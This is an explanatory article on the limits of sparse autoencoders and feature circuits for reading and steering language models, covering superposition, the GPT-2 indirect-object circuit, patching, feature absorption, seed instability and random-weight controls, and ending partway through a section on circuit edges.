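# Limits of sparse autoencoder circuits for reading and steering language models

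## What a feature, a circuit, reading and steering are

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs, using the numbers the network computes along the way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for the first step. A circuit is a description of how several parts together produce one behaviour.

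*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) listed what a good decomposition of a language model would allow, including monitoring the model for a particular feature and changing its behaviour predictably by changing feature values. Fifteen months later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed monitoring and modification among the field's goals in their review, and wrote that the field had "considerable distance to cover" on most of those goals.

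### The residual stream

A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. A transformer, the standard design, first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), and each block adds its output to the running vector h:

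h_new = h_old + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Each block only adds to it, though a later block can cancel an earlier block's output by adding its opposite. After the last layer, a normalisation and a final matrix turn the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can estimate how much one block's output raised or lowered a given token's logit.

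Attention blocks move information between positions in the text. Each block consists of several heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading the residual streams at its own and earlier positions, weighting them, and writing the gathered information into the stream at its own position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons.

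The activations at a layer and position are the numbers the model computes there. They form a point in a space, and a direction in that space is a vector with the same number of entries. The inner product of the activations and the direction measures how far the activations extend along that direction. Inside an MLP block, the axes of the space are special because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no special axes, since one could rotate it, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model with different coordinates.

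### Superposition

Analyzing a language model neuron by neuron is difficult because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) repeats the standard example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests an explanation. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, when one concept is present, others look faintly present too. This interference does little harm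 when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one text, because overlapping concepts then rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data. When five concepts were always present, a network with two dimensions represented only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged in opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this generalises to real networks, and researchers still dispute how much language models depend on superposition.

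A case small enough to check by hand comes from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Three colours share a plane:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far apart as three arrows in a plane can be. Each colour is represented by a sum of the arrows, each scaled by an amount between 0 and 1. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), so the point alone does not determine the colour. Sparsity, which here means allowing at most two of the three amounts to be nonzero, makes the colour readable from the point, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

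### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to learn the directions from the activations. An SAE does this with two equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector with d entries, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector f has many more entries than x. Each entry is the activation value of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The full set of features is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

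‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁

which is the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus α times the sum of the feature values. As Shu and colleagues explain, a large α silences more features and loses information, while a small α gives a better rebuild and features that are harder to interpret. Nothing in the two equations mentions meaning. The labels come afterwards, when a person (or another model) looks at the texts on which a feature is active and names a concept.

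The three colours can serve as a tiny dictionary, with their arrows as both the columns of W_dec and the rows of W_enc, and with the biases set to zero. If x contains 1.0 of red and 0.6 of green, then x = (0.70, 0.52). The encoder computes three inner products, 0.70 for red, 0.10 for green and −0.80 for blue, and ReLU turns the last into zero. The decoder returns 0.70 × red + 0.10 × green = (0.65, 0.09). The reconstruction error is therefore (0.05, 0.43), and its squared length is 0.19, a quarter of the 0.76 for x itself.

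Red and green point partly away from each other, so each lowers the other's value. Better encoder weights would help only partly, because a row of weights that recovers red exactly when green is present gives the wrong amount when blue is present. A large enough penalty also makes training favour understated amounts. With α = 0.1, the true amounts (1.0, 0.6, 0) have a lower total loss than the encoder's amounts (0.16 against 0.27). With α = 0.5, they have a higher one (0.80 against 0.59). Real dictionaries also understate amounts in this way, which is called shrinkage, and they have other failures too.

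### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of a circuit predates SAEs for language models, and its units are attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

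They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a test bench, partly because, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out, the answer is a single token and the templates vary in controlled ways.

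One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven groups. "S" stands for the subject, here John.

| Group (number of heads) | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads (3) | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and write its position |
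| Previous token heads (2) | "went" | copy information about the preceding "John" |
| Induction heads (4) | second "John" | attend to "went", and so produce the same position signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | final "to" | attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
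| Negative name mover heads (2) | final "to" | attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | final "to" | mostly copy names once the name movers are out of action |

The account does not explain what the MLP blocks do, although the model fails the task when all of them after the first layer are disabled. It does explain why no single head performs the whole task. The heads at the second "John" have the information that the name is repeated, the heads at the final "to" produce the answer, and something has to carry that information between the two positions.

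### Ablation and patching

The evidence for that table comes from interventions. Ablating a head means overwriting its output with a fixed value and seeing what changes. Zero is the simplest value, but it is arbitrary because later parts of the model may depend on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they used mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name appears at that position but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

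When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's performance. They then ablated the three name movers, which are the heads that write the answer, in the full model. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been nearly inactive took over the copying. This is how they found the backup group. In general, a small drop after ablation can mean either that a part is unimportant or that another part can take over its function.

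Patching is more selective. The researcher saves an activation from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. Denoising inserts an activation from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts an activation from the corrupted prompt into the normal run, which tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The results can differ sharply. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, noising one of them changes nothing, so both look dispensable, while denoising either one restores the behaviour.

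Patching finds different parts of a model depending on the second prompt. If the second prompt replaces "Mary" with "Alice", patching finds the parts that carry the name's identity. If it swaps the order of the two names, patching finds the parts that carry position. Patching misses any part that behaves the same on both prompts, even if that part is important.

One IOI experiment shows how precise the method can be. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. They patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. Reversing the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both signals lowered it to −3.16, and the name movers copied "John" about as strongly as they had copied "Mary".

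### Reading and steering

Reading means using the activations at some layer and position to infer a statement that can be true or false, such as "a name has just occurred for the second time" or "the next word will be Mary". A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, does this for a concept chosen in advance. SAEs can find concepts that no one specified, though imperfectly, according to an overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from five organisations.

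Steering goes from an intended change in the output to a change in the activations. With an SAE one can choose a new value v for feature i, whose current value is f_i and whose direction is d_i, and replace x with

x + (v − f_i) d_i

The rest of x, including whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild, stays as it was.

The colour example shows how a flaw in the dictionary damages both reading and steering. The vector held 0.6 of green, but the green feature showed only 0.10, so a reader who ignores values below 0.2 would report no green. Someone who tried to remove red by setting its feature from 0.70 to zero would leave 0.3 of the red behind.

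A feature that is useful for reading may not be useful for steering, and vice versa. A feature can track a concept accurately while nothing later in the model uses it, so changing it barely affects the output. Another feature may often be inactive when its concept is present, even though adding a large multiple of its direction to the model's activations fills the output with that concept.

A striking example of reading or steering shows that the method can succeed, but it is weak evidence that the method is reliable. The reliability of reading depends on how often the feature is active when the concept is present and how often it is active when the concept is absent. The reliability of steering depends on how often the intended change follows and on what else changes with it. One example can't establish how often any of this happens, particularly if someone picked it out of thousands of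 features because it was striking.

Even the IOI circuit, which was based on far more than one example, gave a misleading result when the prompts changed. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted the sentence "Mary was happy" so that both names occurred twice. An algorithm that discards repeated names would then have no answer, yet GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary" about 89% of the time. On these changed prompts, the circuit on its own did better than the whole model. Its logit difference was 0.895 times the model's on the original prompts, 1.285 times on the changed prompts, and 2.586 times with a third mention of Mary.

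The ablation caused this by cutting the paths through which any name except the second "John" could reach the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit always suppressed "John" and always got the answer right. No one could have seen this on the original prompts, where only "John" repeats. The circuit still had some value, because when Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they recovered all of the original heads, with some added connections.

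Changing the model raises the same problem. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their training seed. All six solve IOI with at least 98.9% accuracy. In a patching test, the smallest set of heads sufficient to carry the answer contained three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. A reading or steering method tuned to one model's heads would need to be tested again on another model, even if both models gave the same answers.

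## Training a feature dictionary and finding what it misses

To train an SAE, a researcher runs the language model over a large body of text, saves the activations at one place in the model, and fits the SAE to them. The researcher must first choose the place, the text, the number of features, how many features may be active at once, and the rule that sets the others to zero. Each choice involves a tradeoff, and improving the reconstruction makes some of the failures described below worse.

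### Five choices

A dictionary covers only one place in the model, and the information there changes from layer to layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, can identify a word's first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that after about layer 17, attention has moved this information to the position where the model answers, so changing the activations at the word itself has little effect. The drawback of early layers is that their features tend to be active on one particular token, while later features cover a wider range. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) found this pattern in Pythia, a family of open research models.

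A concept that rarely occurs in the training text is unlikely to get a feature in the dictionary. More text helps but takes more computing time. The source of the text also matters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues, who got more repeatable features by training on text that the language model itself had written. Such text presumably leaves out things that the model can read but rarely writes.

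A dictionary's width is the number of features it has. Researchers have trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small with widths from 768 to 98,304. A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better and has room for rarer concepts, but it splits concepts into narrower features, and its features match those of a second dictionary trained the same way less closely.

L0 is the average number of active features per token. A low L0 gives short descriptions, but the features tend to miss many cases even though they are usually right when active, as Chanin and colleagues found for first letters. Raising L0 gives features that catch more cases and produce more false alarms. In Gemma 2 2B, the best balance was at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best balance differed between letters, so Chanin and colleagues warn against treating any value as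 the optimum.

The activation rule determines how the SAE keeps L0 low. The three common rules are:

| Rule | Which numbers from the encoder become zero | What training penalises besides the error | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | negative ones | the sum of the feature values | shrinkage |
| TopK | all but the k largest | nothing | the same k for simple and complicated tokens |
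| JumpReLU | those below a threshold learned for each feature | the number of active features | weak occurrences disappear |

Suppose the encoder computes 5, 3, 0.4 and −1 for one token and 5, 4, 3 and 2.5 for another. TopK with k = 2 keeps two values for each token, so it drops the 3 and the 2.5 from the second. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps two values for the first token and all four for the second. Unlike the L1 penalty, neither rule penalizes the size of a value, so neither encourages the SAE to underestimate it. TopK training can leave some features permanently inactive, and researchers often add a term to the loss to reactivate them. BatchTopK fixes the total number of values kept across a batch of tokens instead of the number kept for each token, and HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of k.

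### What the reconstruction leaves out

No SAE of this kind rebuilds its activations exactly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the reconstruction error is surprisingly predictable, unlike random noise, which one could perhaps ignore. They ran public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations and fitted linear formulas to predict the error from the original activation. They then tested the formulas on 97,000 activations held out from the fitting.

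The formula for the squared length of the error explained between 70% and 95% of its variance. The formula for the whole error vector explained between 15% and 72%, depending on the SAE. A missing feature would produce this pattern, because if the dictionary has nothing along a direction u of length 1, the error contains (u · x)u, which is a linear function of the activation x. Engels and colleagues therefore read the result as a sign that SAEs mostly fail on large linear subspaces. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, because the missing amounts grow with the true ones, but they checked and found that it does not account for the result.

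The part of the error that the linear formula could not predict may be a harder problem. At a fixed L0, its size stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. Engels and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the two parts of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part rebuilt its input less well and its features were harder to interpret, which suggests that this part contains few concepts that a wider dictionary would eventually pick up. A more careful search for the feature values at each token barely reduced the unpredictable error, but predicting it from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers helped more.

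A large reconstruction error on a token is a sign that the dictionary has missed something. A wider dictionary often doesn't help, since large SAEs mostly have large errors on the same tokens as small ones. Circuit builders usually give the error its own node so that the circuit includes its effects.

### Splitting and absorption

A feature in a narrow dictionary often corresponds to several features in a wider one, which is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. A wide dictionary has room for separate features, each of which can fit its own cases more closely than one shared direction could.

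Chanin and colleagues tested for splitting using the first letters of words. They trained a simple classifier on the single most useful feature for a letter, then on the two most useful, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of the letter's words it finds; a perfect score is 1. They counted a split whenever adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one Gemma dictionary, the score for "L" jumped at the second feature because one feature covered lowercase "l" and another uppercase "L". *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test and counts a letter as represented only if F1 is above 0.4. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless if the person using the dictionary finds all the pieces.

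Feature absorption is worse because a feature can look as if it covers a concept while missing particular cases. It occurs when one concept implies another. The word "short" always begins with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction p and "short" by a direction c, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, so that the activation on this word is p + c. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

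- It can use one feature for p and one for c, each with the value 1. Two features are active and the values add up to 2.
- It can use a single feature with the direction (p + c)/√2 and the value √2. One feature is active and the sum is about 1.41.

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower L1 penalty and uses fewer active features. Under TopK, this frees a slot for another feature. In the second reconstruction, the "starts with S" feature must stay at zero on "short", because otherwise the SAE would add p twice. The training objective therefore favors a feature that misses a case it should cover.

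Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect on artificial data with four true features whose directions were perpendicular to each other. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, and changed nothing else. The SAE's feature for 0 was now active only when feature 1 was absent, and its feature for 1 pointed along the sum of both directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features as well as before.

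The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 of one layer 3 SAE is active on most words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is not active on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe for the letter classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which covers "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, is active instead. Its direction overlaps with the probe's by only 0.12, about a fifth of the overlap for 6510, but its activation is about five times as large. It therefore adds about as much "starts with S" to the residual stream as 6510 does when it is active.

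Two ablations confirm that the model uses this contribution. The prompts gave worked examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked about a new word. Chanin and colleagues measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Setting feature 1085 to zero on "short" changed this difference far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 before ablating the feature, the effect almost vanished.

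To estimate how common absorption is, they looked for words that all of a letter's features miss but the probe catches. They counted a case as absorption if a single other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and a smaller number that they trained on Qwen and Llama models with L1 and TopK. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature is only weakly active.

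Absorption is easy to overlook because researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, and all of those texts fit the label. To detect absorption, they have to collect examples of the concept independently and look for ones that don't activate the feature.

### Other seeds and other sizes

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights should ideally make no difference to the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs from different random seeds on the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair the features one to one across the two SAEs, maximizing the average similarity between paired features.

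Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. By this test, 42% of the features were shared, and 30% were in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even when nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

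Some of the unshared features are ones people would want to know about. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it is active. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of longer words. Someone who trained only the other SAE would have no sign that such a feature was possible.

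Settings that produce more detailed dictionaries also make them less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less with more features or a higher k, and more with longer training. L1 dictionaries agreed better across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement, but with smaller L1 dictionaries. Dictionaries differ across seeds because the SAE's loss has many local minima, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

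Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether the unstable features matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at once. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. On average, about 75% did, though most features recurred in either almost all of the other SAEs or almost none. This average is much higher than 42%, but the two figures don't conflict, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary on a different model and compared only the decoder directions.

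Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The fourfold ratio roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features were more often about surface form. Their automatic labels contained the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

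Although the individual directions of the unstable features change from seed to seed, Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy nearly the same subspace each time, so the features are not simply noise. Different runs seem to divide the same region of activation space differently. Pooling many runs and keeping the directions that recur gave a more repeatable dictionary with nearly the same reconstruction quality.

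If SAEs converged on a true list of concepts as they got wider, a larger dictionary should contain every feature in a smaller one, plus some additions, and none of its features should decompose into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested what a smaller SAE misses by adding features to it from a larger one. In GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Features with a closer match tended to make reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. Some features in the larger SAE resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that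 they were combinations of those features.

The sparsity penalty that drives absorption also favours features that stand for combinations of properties. For example, a dictionary can describe any pairing of three colours and three shapes with six features, two of them active at a time, or with nine features, one for each pair such as "blue square", and only one active at a time. Training with a sparsity penalty favours the nine as soon as the dictionary has room for them, even if colour and shape are independent.

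To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They concluded that larger dictionaries are unlikely to produce a final list of units, and recommended trying several dictionary sizes for each task. They left open whether another method could find such a list.

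### Concepts that lie on a curve

An SAE describes a concept by a direction and an amount, but many concepts may not have that form. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differ only in the day of the week, the temperature, the year or the colour. At layer 19, the activations for the days lay around a loop in order, and those for the colours lay on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" also changed the model's output gradually, so the model apparently uses the shape. They call these shapes manifolds, but acknowledge that they may not be manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

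An SAE can represent a loop of weekdays in three ways. In capture, a small fixed group of features acts as coordinates, and each day is a different combination of their values. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the loop, such as a single day, and the features are rarely active together. In dilution, which lies between the two, more features than necessary are active, their stretches overlap, and no small group covers the whole loop.

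Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data made of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAE shattered the shapes when very few features were active, captured them best with about four, and diluted them with many. They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU. The number of features needed to rebuild each shape was well above the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which points to dilution.

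The labels of diluted features are accurate but partial. Most SAEs had features for the decade and for the last digit of the year, the latter each active once every ten years. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where the work was done, one feature on the temperature curve has a label about cold weather and another has one about extreme heat. Neither label indicates that the model has a single scale running from cold to hot.

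Manifolds could also explain part of the seed dependence, because there are many equally good ways to cover a loop with short stretches. They may also keep wider dictionaries from filling in the missing concepts. Training uses new features wherever they reduce the loss most. If covering a common curve more finely reduces the loss more than adding a first feature for a rare concept, an SAE could gain thousands of features and hardly any new concepts. Nobody has established whether this happens in SAEs for real language models.

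One remedy is to group the features after training. Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by how strongly each feature's activity depends on the others'. This recovered the temperature and colour shapes and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Grouping features by similar direction worked badly, since features that cover different parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues regard their method as a workaround, because features that take part in several shapes make the groups less distinct.

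Block-sparse methods build the groups in from the start. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes dividing the encoder's output into blocks of, say, 16 numbers. The simplest version keeps the few blocks with the greatest vector length and sets the others to zero. It keeps every number in the chosen blocks, including negative ones. The penalty on active units therefore no longer pushes the method to split a curve into pieces, as long as the curve fits inside one block.

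On artificial shapes, this method recovered the originals much better than an SAE did, even when Fel and colleagues let the SAE use its best-matching features for each shape. In DINOv3, an image model, the average concept used two to four of the 16 available dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the paper on the method, reports that all three of its variants also describe activations more compactly than dictionaries of single directions. These are the developers' own results, and they come from image models. For language models, the evidence is mainly the shapes found in Llama. A block is also harder to label than a direction, because the label has to describe what changes as the activation moves within the block.

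### A control with random weights

A dictionary may also contain features that are easy to label but reveal little about what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on untrained transformers.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and TopK SAEs with 32 active features. Alongside the trained models, they ran three versions with random weights. The first was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third kept the trained token vectors but randomised everything else. As a negative control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

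For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label based on example texts. It then saw texts with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the negative control was close to 0.5. Standard measures of reconstruction quality, such as the share of variance explained, were also often similar for trained and random weights. The label scores differed more in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

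A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it preserves some of the structure of its input. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find a direction for each common token. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training devices or sports shoes. The feature simply tracked the word, but its automatic label began with people who train others, which made it sound like a concept.

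The one measure that did separate trained models from random ones was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues found that this spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had a group of features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score cannot establish that an SAE has found learned computation. Researchers who report such a score should therefore also report it for a randomised copy of the model. The paper says explicitly that it is not claiming SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains.

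Even a feature found only in a trained model may not be a unit that the model computes with. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers specify. An SAE trained on the second half would probably find features for giraffes and elephants, and a wider one might find a feature for fat giraffes. Each feature would accurately track when the network is drawing that animal, but nothing in the second half uses the concept of a giraffe. With the right fifty numbers, it could draw a unicorn even if no request had ever mentioned one. The SAE would have found clusters in the data, and the fifty numbers that explain the drawing would be spread across them.

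Unlike this network, a language model handles a huge number of subjects and needs only a few of them for any one text, so some real sparsity must exist. A dictionary that has to cover all those subjects also has less room for a separate feature for every animal. Still, the example shows why we need interventions such as ablation, and not only labels, to determine whether the model uses a feature.

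### Benchmarks and recovery theory

A dictionary can fail in so many ways that a single score is not enough to judge it. SAEBench, a public benchmark that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in December 2024, combines tests of reconstruction, automatic labelling, and splitting and absorption on first letters. Paulo and Belrose cite its finding that TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries split features more than L1 dictionaries do. Reconstruction scores would not show this drawback of the newer rules.

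The first-letter tests work because anyone can list every word that begins with S. Most concepts that matter, such as deception, have no complete list of examples, so absorption is harder to measure for them. The labelling test has the weakness Heap and colleagues found, so its results need a random baseline.

Another way to check SAEs is theoretical: assume that activations are sums of true features and work out when an SAE would find them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived an exact formula for the best possible SAE under their assumptions. In general, it does not fully recover the true features. They analyze both shrinkage and vanishing, where a feature is lost altogether. If the true features are extremely sparse, however, the best SAE is unique and recovers all of them. For less sparse cases, they propose weighting parts of the reconstruction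 error differently, and report that this made features more interpretable in their experiments.

Bhalla and colleagues have a related result for manifolds. If a shape lies in a flat space of k dimensions and the dictionary contains k features that span it, an ideal search for feature values will capture the shape as long as every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, which needs two dimensions, the limit is 1/3. Split features often have much higher cosine similarities than this, and a trained encoder only approximates the ideal search.

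Both guarantees require conditions that are hard to meet in ordinary text. Extreme sparsity roughly means that true features hardly ever occur together. But "short" is always an English word, an adjective and a word beginning with S, and absorption arises from this kind of overlap.

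## Building a circuit from features

A trained dictionary shows which features are active on each token, but not which of them affected the model's answer or how one feature led to another. Wang and colleagues could study GPT-2 small's attention heads one at a time because there are only 144. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 19 dictionaries for Pythia 70M, with about 620,000 features in total, and a feature can have a different effect at every position in the text. Running the model once for each feature and position would take far too long, so circuit builders estimate the effects from gradients.

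A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one number inside the model changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, computes the gradients for every number in the model, so estimating hundreds of thousands of effects takes little compute.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues looked for the features that a model uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. They used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured m = log P("are") − log P("is"), which is higher when the model gives "are" more probability relative to "is".

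They began by inserting an SAE at each chosen place in the model and writing the activation vector there as

x = (each feature's value × its direction, added up) + b + ε

Here b is a fixed vector, and ε is the part of x that the SAE did not reconstruct, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. This vector becomes the error node. Because the sum includes ε, x keeps its original value and the model's output doesn't change, but each feature value is now a separate number with its own gradient.

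The software has to hold ε constant while it computes those gradients. Since ε is x minus the reconstruction, recalculating it after a change in a feature would cancel the change exactly, and every feature would seem to have no effect.

The next step is to score the nodes. Patching would measure a feature's effect by replacing its value on "The teacher" with its value on "The teachers" and recording the change in m. Marks and colleagues estimate this change as

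score = (value on "The teachers" − value on "The teacher") × gradient of m

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has the value 0 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, and the gradient is 0.2. Its score is 0.6, so patching it should raise m by about 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node. If there is no natural second prompt, the replacement value is zero, and the score estimates the effect of ablating the feature.

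They then average the scores over many examples. In templated sentences, where the fifth word always plays the same role, they treat a feature at two positions as two nodes. In ordinary text the positions don't line up, so they first add up a feature's scores over all positions. Finally, they keep the nodes whose scores are above a threshold in absolute value, score the edges between them, and apply another threshold to those scores.

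Researchers have to choose the thresholds. For sentences beginning like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues set the node threshold fairly high, at 0.1, so that they could label every node by hand. The 86 remaining nodes alone kept only about a fifth of the model's performance. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of the clause after it, and others made the matching verb form more likely.

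### Correcting edges for indirect paths

An edge from A to C should show how much A affects C directly, but the gradient of C with respect to A includes every route between them. Suppose that raising A by 1 changes B by 0.8, that raising B by 1 changes C by 0.5, and that raising A by 1 changes C by 0.9 in total. Then

effect through B = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

direct effect = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5

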